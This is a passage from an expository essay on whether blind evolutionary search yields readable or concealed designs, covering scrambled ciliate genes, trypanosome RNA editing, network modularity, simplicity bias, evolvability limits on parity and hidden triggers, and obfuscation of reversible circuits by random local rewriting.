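Real pointers contain too little information for this. Most are between 2 and 20 bases long, and few are unique. A particular ten-base sequence would occur nearly a thousand times by chance in the 496 million bases of the germline genome, counting both strands.

The cell gets the missing information from its old working nucleus. Before that nucleus breaks down, the cell copies its chromosomes into RNA, and these copies serve as templates for the new ones. Lindblad, Bracht and colleagues (2017), in *Thousands of RNA-cached copies of whole chromosomes*, found RNA copies of 10,507 different chromosomes, more than two-thirds of the chromosomes with a complete sequence. They then used a different test to look for templates of five chromosomes missing from that survey, and found all five. In earlier experiments, the same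 laboratory had injected mating cells with templates whose pieces were in the wrong order. The offspring built chromosomes in that order and passed the mistake on through several sexual generations.

The key to a scrambled gene is therefore an unscrambled copy of the gene. Biologists could use the same key, because every cell contains both the scrambled and the working version. They first sequenced the working genome, as *The Oxytricha trifallax Macronuclear Genome* (2013) describes, and then matched the germline against it. Finding pieces of a known sequence in a longer one is routine for a computer, even with 225,000 pieces.

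### Genes with missing letters

A trypanosome's mitochondrion, the part of the cell that releases energy from food, has its own DNA in two kinds of interlinked rings. The large rings, or maxicircles, carry 18 genes for proteins. Twelve of these are called "cryptogenes", meaning hidden genes, because the cell must edit their RNA copies before it can make proteins from them. The editing adds or removes only uridine (U), the RNA counterpart of T in DNA. According to *Assembly and annotation of the mitochondrial minicircle genome of a differentiation-competent strain of Trypanosoma brucei*, nine of the twelve RNA copies each need hundreds of insertions and dozens of deletions. In some, editing produces more than half of the finished sequence.

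Rob Benne and his colleagues discovered RNA editing in 1986 in a much milder case, the gene for one part of the respiratory enzyme cytochrome oxidase. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, and this gene appeared broken because its groups went out of step partway through. *Current Status of Regulatory Non-Coding RNAs Research in the Tritryp* recounts that the RNA contained four uridines that the DNA did not encode, and these put the groups back in step.

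Those four letters had to come from somewhere. *Stunning Intricacies of RNA Editing Complexes RECC, RESC, and REH2C* (2026) credits several laboratories with showing in the 1990s that short guide RNAs supply the information. Each is about 40 to 60 letters long, and most of their genes are on the small rings, or minicircles. One end of a guide is an anchor of 6 to 11 letters that pairs with the message beside the stretch to be edited. In this invented example, the anchor is the last eight letters of the guide:

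```
Message before:   G A - - G C A C G A C A
Guide:            C U A A C G U G C U G U
Message after:    G A U U G C A C G A C A
```

A pairs with U, and G with C. The two As in the middle of the guide have no partner in the original message, so the editing enzymes cut the message there and insert two Us. If the message has a U that matches nothing in the guide, the enzymes remove it. A heavily edited message may need up to ten guides, one after another, and some can attach only after the edits from an earlier guide have been made.

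Biologists broke the code by comparing finished messages with the DNA. Editing changes only the Us, so the other letters keep their order. If we delete every U from the two versions of the message above, both become GAGCACGACA, so it is easy to match a finished message to its gene. Biologists can then search the minicircles for guides, which are sequences that pair with the finished message. The search has to let G pair with U as well as with C, because real guides use both pairings. *A comparison of three approaches for the discovery of novel tripartite attachment complex proteins in Trypanosoma brucei* cites a count of about 1,300 guide genes on some 400 kinds of minicircle.

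Someone with only the maxicircles would be stuck, like a reader of Thompson's 1,800 configuration bits, because part of the information is elsewhere. In the trypanosome, though, the rest is in the same mitochondrion. An obfuscated program has to stay unreadable even to someone who has all of it, and it runs without ever producing a readable version of itself. *Oxytricha* and the trypanosome both produce a readable version of every gene they use, because they need it to make the proteins.

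### How unnecessary machinery becomes necessary

It is hard to see what either organism gains by storing a gene in a form it cannot use. One answer is that it may gain nothing. Constructive neutral evolution is a theory of how complexity can build up without any benefit, which Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999 and Michael Gray and colleagues extended in 2010. *Can transcriptome size and off-target effects explain the contrasting evolution of mitochondrial vs nuclear RNA editing?* (2025) describes how it applies to editing:

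1. The cell already has enzymes and guides that can insert a U at a certain place, although no gene needs this yet.
2. A mutation deletes the T at that place. This would normally ruin the gene, but editing restores the letter in the RNA, so the mutation is neutral.
3. By chance, the mutation spreads through the whole population. The cell now depends on editing, and selection preserves the machinery, although the cell works no better than before.

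The same thing can then happen at other places. Suppose the cell could edit 100 places in a gene and has already lost the T at five of them. It could tolerate 95 more deletions, but only five insertions would make it less dependent on editing, and it could safely lose the editing machinery only after all five. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* (2025) calls this a probabilistic ratchet, because reversal is possible but there are many more ways to go forward.

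The best experimental support comes from a proton pump, a molecular machine that makes compartments of the cell acidic. It contains a ring of proteins. In the ancestors of fungi, the gene for one of these proteins was duplicated, and the ring now needs both descendants as well as a third, older protein. In 2012, Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues reconstructed the original protein and showed that it could fill the positions of both descendants. As *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* explains, each descendant had lost one of the surfaces by which it attached to its neighbours, and a single mutation was enough to recreate each loss. The ring became more complicated because each descendant could fill fewer positions than the original. This shows that a neutral route existed, although it cannot rule out that the fungi also gained a small advantage along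 the way.

The evidence about *Oxytricha* comes from comparing species. Feng and colleagues favor a model in which the cell accidentally duplicates a piece of a gene and can use either copy. Mutations gradually ruin one copy. If the surviving copy is in the wrong place, the gene depends on unscrambling, and the ruined copy becomes part of the DNA that the cell deletes.

They tested this in a more distant relative, *Euplotes woodruffi*, where only 7.3 percent of genes are scrambled and the most scrambled gene has 20 scrambled junctions. If the model is right, a displaced piece should resemble the deleted DNA that occupies its proper place. The lengths of the displaced pieces and the corresponding deleted DNA were strongly correlated. Among 248 pairs of similar length, 90 percent still shared a core sequence, and these cores were about 97.5 percent identical. Across the three species they studied,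 the resemblance was strongest in genes that had become scrambled recently, as expected if the deleted copies were decaying.

Other biologists have proposed benefits, none of which involves keeping information secret. Landweber told Princeton University in 2014 that *Oxytricha* protects its DNA "through a novel method of encryption", and linked this to its success around the world. But wide distribution is weak evidence, since many microbes with unscrambled genes are also widespread. For trypanosomes, *Alternative mRNA Editing in Trypanosomes Is Extensive and May Contribute to Mitochondrial Protein Diversity* reports that the cell edits some messenger RNAs in many ways. Researchers had largely dismissed the variants as errors, but some may code for extra proteins. That would be a benefit, but it could have arisen long after editing became unavoidable.

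### Parasites as opponents

Immune systems do have opponents, since many parasites produce proteins that interfere with the signals a host uses to organize its defence. Salathé and Soyer (2008) simulated this contest in *Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss in host signaling networks*.

Each of their 1,000 hosts began with the same network of four proteins. One received a signal, another produced the response, and the two in between could switch other proteins on or off. Mutations could add or remove proteins and connections, up to a limit of ten proteins. Each parasite disabled one kind of protein between the two ends. The two sides had opposite interests:

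host fitness = 1 − v × (1 − e^(−d))

parasite fitness = 1 − e^(−d)

Here d measures how far the parasite has pushed the network's response away from the original one, and v is the parasite's virulence, between 0 and 1.

In 40 percent of the simulations, the hosts never escaped. In the others, they evolved networks that kept working when they lost a protein. Salathé and Soyer also evolved networks without parasites, under several other conditions, and measured how much fitness the networks lost on average when one gene was deleted. A loss of 0 means that the deletion did no harm:

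| What the networks faced | Average loss of fitness |
|---|---|
| Evolving parasites | 0.35 |
| A different protein disabled every generation | 0.38 |
| A different protein disabled every 50 generations | 0.40 |
| A different protein disabled every 200 generations | 0.45 |
| Changes in the response required | 0.80–0.85 |
| Mutations only | 0.97–0.99 |

Most of the effect therefore comes from having proteins disabled at all. A toxin that switches targets on a schedule does nearly as well as an evolving parasite. Parasites produced strong robustness in seven runs out of ten, compared with three for the toxin that switched every 50 generations, but ten runs is a small sample. Robustness also tended to last longer after Salathé and Soyer removed the parasites. Networks that relied on spare proteins soon lost them, while those that relied on the arrangement of their connections stayed robust.

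The parasites' targets change by random mutation, and the parasites that do the most damage leave the most offspring, so two blind searches are working against each other. The hosts evolved so that disabling a single protein had less effect. Disabling one protein at a time is also a standard way for biologists to study a network, so a biologist who used only single knockouts would learn less from the evolved network than from its ancestor. This is a kind of concealment, but it only works against that method. A biologist could also knock out proteins in pairs, and with at most eight proteins between the network's two ends, there are at most 28 pairs to test.

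An opponent can also make a network simpler. In 2018, Edward Schrom, Joaquín Prada and Andrea Graham simulated immune networks under attack from evolving parasites that disrupted their signals. The hosts tended to evolve defences that were always on, even when it would have been better to switch them on only during an infection, because a switch gives the parasite something to sabotage. The few networks that could both switch on and resist sabotage had many parallel pathways with few connections between them, which should be easier to read than densely connected ones. *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence* (2016) also found that evolving parasites favour defences that are always on. In *How the Structure of Signaling Regulation Evolves* (2024), feedback loops at the start of the signalling pathway evolved only if the pathogen was not coevolving with the receptor that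 detects it.

Bacteria come closer to being an opponent that can read a virus's genome. Many of them store short pieces of viral DNA and use RNA copies of these to recognize and cut the same sequence if the virus returns, a defence known as CRISPR. A single changed base in the matching stretch can often let the virus escape, because the defence looks for a match and does not analyse what the virus's genes do. It therefore favours viruses with altered sequences, but puts no pressure on them to hide what their genes are for.

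## When does blind search produce readable structure?

Natural evolution produces some orderly designs. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post about a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon, gives several examples. Parts of a protein often keep working when biologists fuse them to another protein, and swapping a bacterium's receptor circuit makes it follow a different chemical. Simulated evolution usually produces designs without modules, but researchers have found several conditions that lead to modular designs and that they can reproduce on a computer.

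### Recurring circuits in gene networks

In 2002, Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute searched the known gene network of *E. coli* for small wiring patterns. They compared the network with randomized versions in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. A pattern that is significantly more common in the real network is called a network motif. One motif, the feed-forward loop, appeared 40 times in the real network and about seven times in the average randomized one.

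In a feed-forward loop, gene X regulates gene Y, and both regulate gene Z. Suppose that both are activators and that Z needs both of them. When a signal switches X on, the protein made by Y starts to accumulate:

Y(t) = Y_max × (1 − e^(−αt))

Here α is the rate at which the cell loses the protein through breakdown and dilution. Z stays off until Y reaches a threshold K, which takes

T = (1/α) × ln(1 / (1 − K/Y_max))

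If K is half of Y_max, the delay equals the protein's half-life. With a half-life of 30 minutes, a ten-minute signal raises Y to only 21 percent of its maximum, too little to switch Z on. An hour-long signal switches Z on after 30 minutes. When the signal ends, Z switches off at once, because it needs X as well as Y. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. Alon's group later measured this delayed start and immediate stop in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose.

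Understanding one feed-forward loop gives you a good first guess about the next one, but the wiring alone doesn't determine what a loop does. If Z needs only one of its two activators, the same loop delays switching off instead of switching on. In 2006, Piers Ingram and colleagues showed that another motif, in which two regulators share two targets, could behave in many ways depending on the strengths of its connections.

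Biologists disagree about why motifs are common. Alon's group took their abundance as a sign that selection favored them for their function. In support, Gavin Conant and Andreas Wagner reported in 2003 that most copies of a motif in *E. coli* and yeast did not descend from one ancestral circuit, so the same pattern must have evolved many times. Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in 2004 that whether a motif counts as unusually common depends on which randomized networks are used for comparison. They found an excess of feed-forward loops even in a toy network whose nodes connected at random, but mostly to near neighbors.

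Gene duplication can produce the pattern too. Suppose gene X activates itself and gene Z. If a copying error duplicates X together with its control region, each copy activates both copies and Z. If one of the two connections between the copies then disappears, one copy activates the other and both activate Z, which is a feed-forward loop. Selection and network growth can both explain a surplus of loops, so we can't tell from the number of loops which one caused it. The arabinose experiment shows that a loop works as a filter, but not that it spread for that reason.

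### Goals that share subproblems

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Alon evolved simulated circuits of NAND gates with four inputs. They used two goals:

goal 1 = (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

goal 2 = (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

When Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits under a single fixed goal, the circuits computed the right answer but had no clear modules. Switching between goals every 20 generations produced circuits with separate XOR modules, and these circuits reached a given level of performance much faster.

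This is probably because a modular circuit needs few changes when the goal switches. A textbook circuit for goal 1 uses four NAND gates for each XOR and two for the final AND. Converting it to goal 2 only requires replacing the AND with an OR, which takes three NAND gates, while the eight gates in the XORs stay the same. In a tangled circuit, the same conversion may require changes throughout. Every switch therefore favors lineages whose circuits are a few mutations away from solutions to both goals. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, later reproduced both the modules and the speed-up in a model simple enough to solve with equations.

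Kashtan and Alon also evolved neural networks that looked at a "retina" of eight pixels. The networks had to report whether certain patterns, called objects, appeared on the left side AND the right, or in the alternating version, on the left OR the right. Researchers usually measure the modularity of such a network with a quantity called Q. In its simplest form, which ignores the direction of connections, it is

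Q = Σ [l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)²]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of connections in the whole network, l_s is the number inside module s, and d_s is the number of connection ends attached to its nodes. The second term is the share of connections we would expect inside the module if connections were random. Two triangles joined by a single connection have L = 7, with l_s = 3 and d_s = 7 for each triangle, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36. If we treat the whole network as a single module, Q is 0.

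In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) repeated the retina task and found a median Q of only 0.18 under a fixed goal. Switching goals at the most effective rate raised Q to a level similar to the 0.42 they achieved by another method, described below. Slower switching had less effect.

Changing goals produce modular structure only if the goals share parts. If the goals change completely at random, there is no common structure for the search to build on. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites, with the host's entire target pattern alternating. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest.

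Alon attributes natural modules to environments that change one part at a time. An animal that moves to a new habitat may need to digest different food while breathing exactly as before, which favors separate organs for the two jobs. The ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins, has had almost the same task throughout its history, and most of its pieces have no obvious separate function. These examples fit the theory, but Clune and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change this way, or whether they change fast enough to produce modules.

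### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues tested a different explanation for modules, which does not need a changing environment. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal. If selection favors networks with less wiring, modules might appear as a side effect.

They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations on the fixed AND version of the retina task. In half of the runs, only the number of correct answers on the 256 possible images counted. In the other half, the search also tried to minimize the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. This second objective was deliberately weak, and affected selection only 25 percent of the time. They ran each version 50 times and then tested how quickly perfect networks adapted when the goal changed:

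| Median result, except where stated | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

To see why the extra constraint improved the scores, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many high-cost, tangled ones, so nothing pushes a search for performance alone out of the tangled region. The lowest-cost perfect networks were all highly modular, and penalizing connection cost pushed the search towards them. These networks also had fewer connections to get right.

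Several controls support this account. Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results, but giving each network a random number as its second objective did not. Networks became neither sparser nor more modular when mutations were ten times as likely to delete a connection as to add one. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, with small modules combined into larger ones. Hierarchy did not evolve without the cost, even when the task was hierarchical.

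The kind of mutation can also matter. In many simulations, a mutation adds a random number to the strength of a connection. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that such mutations rarely lead to sparse or modular networks. Mutations that multiply the strength by a random number do lead to such networks if the goal is itself modular. A conference abstract of the same name explains that a connection of strength 0.01 is still very weak after a mutation doubles it, so connections that come close to zero tend to stay there. The abstract argues that multiplication is the better model of real mutations. If so, part of the order in living networks could come from variation rather than from selection.

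Clune and colleagues write that their modular networks are easier to understand. They did not test this on readers, but in 39 percent of the runs with a penalty on connections, the network contained one node whose output always matched the correct answer to the left-hand question and another that did the same for the right-hand one. No run without the penalty produced such a pair. A reader who probed these nodes could quickly work out the network's method.

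However, 44 percent of the runs with a connection cost failed to separate left from right, and modules in the wiring do not always correspond to parts of the task. The cost raised Q even on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once. A reader who assumed that each cluster solved its own subproblem would look for subproblems that don't exist. It is also uncertain how far the result applies to genomes. The best evidence that selection minimizes connections comes from blood vessels and nervous systems, and Clune and colleagues offer only hypotheses about similar costs in gene networks.

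### Why simple results are common

In the examples so far, order came from something the experimenter added to the score, the goal or the mutations. Another kind of order arises without any such addition, because random changes produce some outcomes far more often than others, and the common outcomes tend to be simple.

Random typing on a keyboard with M keys has a 1 in M^1000 chance of producing a particular string of 1,000 digits. But if a computer runs whatever is typed as a program, 21 correct keystrokes are enough to make it print "01" 500 times, so the chance of getting that 1,000-digit string is at least about 1 in M^21. A string with no pattern has no such short program. Genes resemble the program more than the printed string, since they specify a process that builds the organism.

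Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, turned this idea into a bound for a wide class of systems:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a K̃(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a random input, such as a random genotype, produces the output x. K̃(x) is an estimate of x's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates x. The true value can't be computed in general, so researchers usually estimate it from how far a compression algorithm can shrink x. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on x. For the folding of RNA molecules with 55 bases, a is about 0.32, so every ten extra units of complexity lower the bound by a factor of about nine.

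The bound holds because anyone who knows the rules of a system can list all its outputs with their probabilities, and can then identify any output x with a code of about log₂(1/P(x)) bits. An output that occurs once in 1,024 trials, for example, needs about ten bits. A common output therefore always has a short description.

This works only if the rules take little space to describe, there are many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, the system is nonlinear, and it does not produce many pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compression algorithm even when a short program generates them. Dingle and colleagues give a counterexample in which a large table of random numbers determines the output. Some outputs are much more common than others, but the common ones are no simpler. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) states that nobody has yet determined in general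 which systems show the bias.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) shows that outputs with probabilities far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs account for only a small share of total probability.

### Protein complexes, RNA and yeast

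Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, looked for the bias in biology. Many proteins work in complexes of several units stuck together. In a database of 34,287 structures, the most common complexes of six units were highly symmetric and needed only a few kinds of contact surface.

Selection might favor symmetric complexes for some other reason, such as stability, so Johnston and colleagues simulated evolution without any such advantage. They used square tiles that assemble into flat shapes, and gave every shape of 16 tiles the same top fitness. Only 17 of the 13,079,255 possible shapes look the same after a quarter turn, but these made up about 30 percent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations. A symmetric shape can reuse the same few tiles, which leaves most of the genome free to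 vary, so random mutation produces the shape more often. Johnston and colleagues conclude that this bias is the main reason real protein complexes are symmetric. The simulation shows that it could be the main reason, although they concede that the close numerical match between tiles and proteins is probably partly luck.

RNA allows a more direct test, because software can predict how a sequence folds. A database of natural RNA molecules with 30 bases contained 17,603 of the roughly 3 million possible folds. Folds that are common among random sequences were also common in the database, with a correlation of 0.71. For molecules with 100 bases, grouped by a coarser description of shape, the correlation was 0.92.

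The gene network was a published model of the yeast cell cycle, with 60 equations and 156 adjustable parameters. Johnston and colleagues tried 5 million random settings and recorded how the amount of one protein complex rose and fell. Simple curves were by far the most common, and normal yeast's curve was both the simplest and the most frequent they found. They caution that the argument may fail for traits that many genes affect, where selection works mostly on variants already present in the population.

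### A billion random programs

Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf (2022), in *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming*, measured the same bias in computer programs. Each program had six instructions and computed one output bit from three input bits. There are 200 possible instructions, and so 200^6, or 6.4 × 10^13, programs, but only 256 different functions for them to compute. A random sample of one billion programs included 239 of the 256. Nearly 11 percent of the sample always output 0. The table gives some of the other functions, with the smallest number of working instructions that Hu and colleagues found for each in a separate sample of programs of up to 20 instructions:

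| The output is 1 when | Working instructions needed | Programs in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| one particular input is 0 | 1 | 46 million |
| one particular input is 1 and the other two are not both 1 | 2 | 1.3 million |
| one particular input differs from the AND of the other two | 4 | 772 |
| exactly two inputs are 1 | 8 | 0 |

In *How the Combinatorics of Neutral Spaces Leads Genetic Programming to Discover Simple Solutions*, Banzhaf, Hu and Ochoa (2024) attribute the exponential decline in the number of programs to inert code. A function that needs two of a program's six instructions leaves four places free, which can hold up to 200^4, or 1.6 billion, combinations of instructions that do nothing. A function that needs five leaves one place free, with at most 200 possibilities.

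The bias also affects the route a search takes. When Hu and colleagues made the third function in the table the target, most successful searches reached it through two simpler functions. More than a million programs in the sample computed each of these two functions, while at most about 3,000 computed each of the other functions one output bit away from the target.

### Simple behaviour, tangled text

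K̃(x) measures the complexity of the phenotype, which in a program is the function it computes. People reading a program have to read its genotype, so a bias toward low K̃(x) would not show that blind search favors readable designs.

In a separate sample of a million programs, Hu and colleagues found that 73.8 percent of mutations were neutral. A population can therefore change the text of its programs almost without limit and still compute the same simple function. Most of the versions it can reach are untidy. Of the XOR trees with up to 11 nodes, 96 percent have all 11, although seven are enough. Free space lets many different programs compute a simple function, so a search rarely finds the shortest one. Bloat is an extreme case of this, in which nothing limits a program's length.

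The yeast result has the same limitation. The simulation shows that a complicated network often produces a simple curve, but it cannot show that evolution favors simple networks, because all 5 million settings used the same 60 equations.

Protein complexes and RNA folds are different because the phenotype is itself the physical structure that biologists want to describe. A ring of six identical proteins is easy to describe given the shape of one protein and how it attaches to the next. The DNA that encodes the protein may still be full of historical accidents, but biologists can understand the ring without understanding them.

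Simple behaviour makes a program easier to predict, even if its code is hard to read. Someone can summarize what it does on every input they have tried without knowing how it works. As with the password program, though, the summary may be wrong about inputs nobody has tried.

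## Could blind search produce a design that resists every efficient reader?

The password program behaves simply on almost every input, with a single hidden exception. Blind search could produce something like it through selection, or through drift without selection. Learning theory gives good reasons to doubt that selection could do it. Drift is harder to rule out, because cryptographers have proposed hiding programs by a process much like drift.

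### What selection can find

In 2007, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of evolution. An organism meets conditions x drawn from a fixed distribution, and an "ideal function" f gives the best response to each. If every response is +1 or −1, the performance of a genotype r is

performance(r) = average of r(x) × f(x)

An organism that is always right scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0. In each generation, an efficient procedure makes some mutants and estimates their performance from a sample of conditions. If any mutants are clearly better than the parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about equally well may replace it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process can get as close to a perfect score as we like while the numbers of mutants, samples and generations grow only polynomially with the number of inputs.

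In Valiant's model of evolution, the procedure that makes the mutants can be any efficient algorithm that learns about f only through performance. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) recounts that Vitaly Feldman proved this model equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries. Such a learner can only propose a function and find out roughly how well it performs, without ever seeing an input with its correct answer. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* calls this a performance query. Evolution in Valiant's model therefore cannot efficiently find anything that such a learner cannot efficiently learn.

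The model allows some functions to evolve, such as the AND of any group of inputs when all inputs are equally likely. XOR, the two-input case of parity, shows what goes wrong with others:

| x | y | Candidate: x | Target: x AND y | Target: x XOR y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A program that just outputs x is right in three of the four cases if the target is x AND y, so it gets credit for half a solution. If the target is x XOR y, it is right in two, which is no better than guessing.

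### Parity gives no partial credit

A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its relevant inputs are 1. Suppose a program ignores one relevant input. We can sort all the cases into pairs that differ only in that input. The program gives the same answer to both cases in a pair, but the correct answers differ, so it is right exactly once per pair and in exactly half of all cases, whatever it does with the other inputs. A program that computes the parity of 19 of the 20 relevant inputs therefore scores no better than one that ignores all 20.

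Programs that read every input hardly do better. For any program with n inputs, the squares of its scores against all 2^n possible parities add up to 1, so its score can be 0.001 or more from zero against at most a million of them. With 100 inputs there are about 1.3 × 10^30 parities. If the target is picked at random from these, a search that tries a billion programs has less than one chance in 10^15 of trying even one that scores that far from zero. Until it does, the scores give almost no information about the target.

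The difficulty comes from the feedback. A learner who sees inputs with their correct answers can treat each pair as a linear equation and solve for the relevant inputs, usually with little more than 100 examples.

The result also depends on the inputs being uniform. If each input is 1 only 10 percent of the time, a parity program that leaves out one relevant input is right 90 percent of the time. Leaving out two gives 82 percent, and three about 76 percent, so selection can favor programs that include more of the relevant inputs. Rewarding intermediate steps also helps. In Avida, EQU is a two-input parity function with its output reversed, and it evolved only in populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions.

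### Parity in genetic programming

Vanneschi, Pirola and colleagues (2006), in *A Quantitative Study of Neutrality in GP Boolean Landscapes*, examined how parity looks to a search that evolves program trees. They generated every tree up to a small depth for two inputs, once with XOR and NOT as the available functions and once with only NAND. They then linked trees that differ by one small mutation:

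| | XOR and NOT | NAND |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 5,552 | 1,446 |
| Perfect trees | 660 | 8 |
| Groups of equally fit trees connected by mutations | 1,389 | 31 |

With XOR and NOT, a tree can only be right in all cases, none, or exactly half. The 4,164 half-right trees form one plateau, and all the other trees are one mutation away from it. The search has no guidance on the plateau, but it soon finds a perfect tree because so many are next to the plateau. The NAND trees do get partial credit, but following it often doesn't lead to a perfect tree. Of the nine groups of NAND trees that are wrong in one case out of four, five are traps, from which no single mutation leads to a better tree. The NAND version is generally hard to solve with genetic programming.

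XOR makes the problem easy because every tree built from XOR and NOT computes a parity of some of the inputs, or its opposite. The person who supplied XOR had therefore already provided much of the solution. Even with XOR, the share of trees that depend on every input falls as inputs are added, from a quarter with two inputs to what would be about one large tree in a million with 20.

### Hitting a trigger by chance

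A secret trigger offers even less guidance. Suppose a program scores only if it contains one particular string of k bits. A near miss earns nothing, so the search can only guess. Each random guess succeeds with probability 1/2^k, and the expected number of guesses is 2^k:

| Length of the string | Expected guesses | Time at a million guesses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
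| 20 bits | 1.05 million | one second |
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 13 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years |

If the score counted matching bits instead, the search could flip one bit at a time and keep the improvements. It would find all 128 bits in at most 129 tests.

By the same arithmetic, a random test would rarely set off a trigger that a program already contained. A run of 10,000 generations, with 1,000 programs each tested on 1,000 fresh inputs per generation, makes 10^10 tests. If every program had the same 20-bit trigger, the tests would set it off about 9,500 times. With a 64-bit trigger, the chance of setting it off even once would be about one in two billion.

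Selection can make a fault rarer, though. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer whenever one particular input is 1. A mutation that makes the fault depend on a second input as well halves the number of errors, so selection favors it. Once the fault depends on ten inputs, it occurs in one case out of 1,024 and barely affects a score based on 1,000 tests. Deleting the fault would have been better, but selection can only use the mutations that occur. The resulting fault is rare but not concealed, because the ten conditions are still in the program's text and a reader who tried a million random inputs would see the fault about a thousand times.

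### Behaviour that no test reaches

When no test reaches a piece of behaviour, changes to it don't affect fitness, so selection doesn't remove, improve or repair the code responsible.

Such code decays quickly. Thompson's search flipped an average of 2.7 of the 1,800 bits in each new string. Suppose some untested behaviour depended on 50 of those bits, and any flip among them would spoil it. It would have about a 93 percent chance of surviving one round of mutation, and about a 0.06 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds.

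A trigger of a few instructions could easily appear by accident and last for a while. A hashed password check would be harder to evolve because it needs many operations that all work together, and selection would not favor the first half of them before the second half existed.

Untested behaviour can last much longer if it shares parts with tested behaviour. Thompson's circuit was selected for telling tones apart and never received single pulses during evolution. Selection still maintained its response to single pulses, because they acted on the same parts as the tones.

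### Hard to find, hard to analyse, or hiding something

A design that blind search cannot find may be very easy to read. Selection cannot find the parity of 60 inputs out of 100, but one line of text describes it completely. Kanade lists other readable examples. Feldman showed that no mechanism that has to work for every distribution of inputs can evolve linear separators, which are weighted votes with a threshold, or decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules. This holds even if the mechanism only has to do slightly better than chance.

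A design may also be hard to analyse by accident, without hiding any particular fact. Someone with a tangled circuit of a million gates may never find the smallest equivalent circuit but still learn everything they wanted to know about it. The password program, by contrast, hides a specific fact, the string it accepts, from every efficient reader.

Evolvability theory limits which functions selection can find, but not how tangled their programs can be, because a scrambled program for AND scores as well as a plain one. If drift among equally good versions could scramble a program thoroughly enough, concealment could arise without being selected for.

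### Obfuscation by random rewriting

In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* (2024), Canetti, Chamon and colleagues proposed obfuscating circuits in roughly this way. They make a huge number of small random changes to a circuit, each of which preserves what the circuit computes. Anyone could undo a single change, but the researchers hope that nobody could undo them all.

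They use reversible circuits, which have a fixed number of wires. Each gate may flip one wire, depending on the values of two others, and applying the same gate twice undoes it. Any ordinary circuit can be embedded in a reversible one of similar size. Here is a small rewrite, using gates that look at only one other wire:

```
Before              After
b := b XOR a        c := c XOR b
c := c XOR b        c := c XOR a
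                    b := b XOR a
```

Both versions add a to b, and add a and b to c. A later rewrite might replace the last of the new gates along with some of its neighbours, which would make the first rewrite harder to detect.

This method fails if it rewrites only short runs of consecutive gates. Such rewrites mostly reorder gates that don't interact, and a reader can undo this by sorting the gates into a standard order. Canetti and colleagues therefore rewrite groups of gates that interact through shared wires, even if the gates are not next to each other in the list.

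Their scheme has two stages. The "inflationary" stage replaces small groups of perhaps two gates with larger equivalents of perhaps ten. Canetti and colleagues describe an attack on this stage in which an attacker repeatedly finds a cluster of gates and replaces it with a smaller equivalent. The "kneading" stage is meant to stop this attack by replacing larger groups with random equivalents of the same size, which spreads the redundancy over larger and larger regions until no small cluster can be shrunk.

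For a circuit with n wires, the scheme needs roughly n^4 gates after inflation and n^5 kneading steps. For 64 wires that is about 17 million gates and a billion steps, if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

### What the security claim rests on

This process is only meant to obfuscate random circuits of limited length. A second construction uses it to obfuscate any circuit:

1. Obfuscate a random circuit twice, and join one result to the reverse of the other. The combined circuit does nothing, but should look random.
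2. Repeat this until one of these circuits begins with the gate you want to hide, then remove that gate. Since the gate undoes itself, the remaining circuit does exactly what the gate did.
3. Do the same for every gate in the program, join the results in order, and obfuscate again around each joint.

Canetti and colleagues prove that this construction achieves indistinguishability obfuscation if the scheme for random circuits is secure and a new assumption holds. They offer only informal arguments for the scheme itself and call the analysis far from rigorous.

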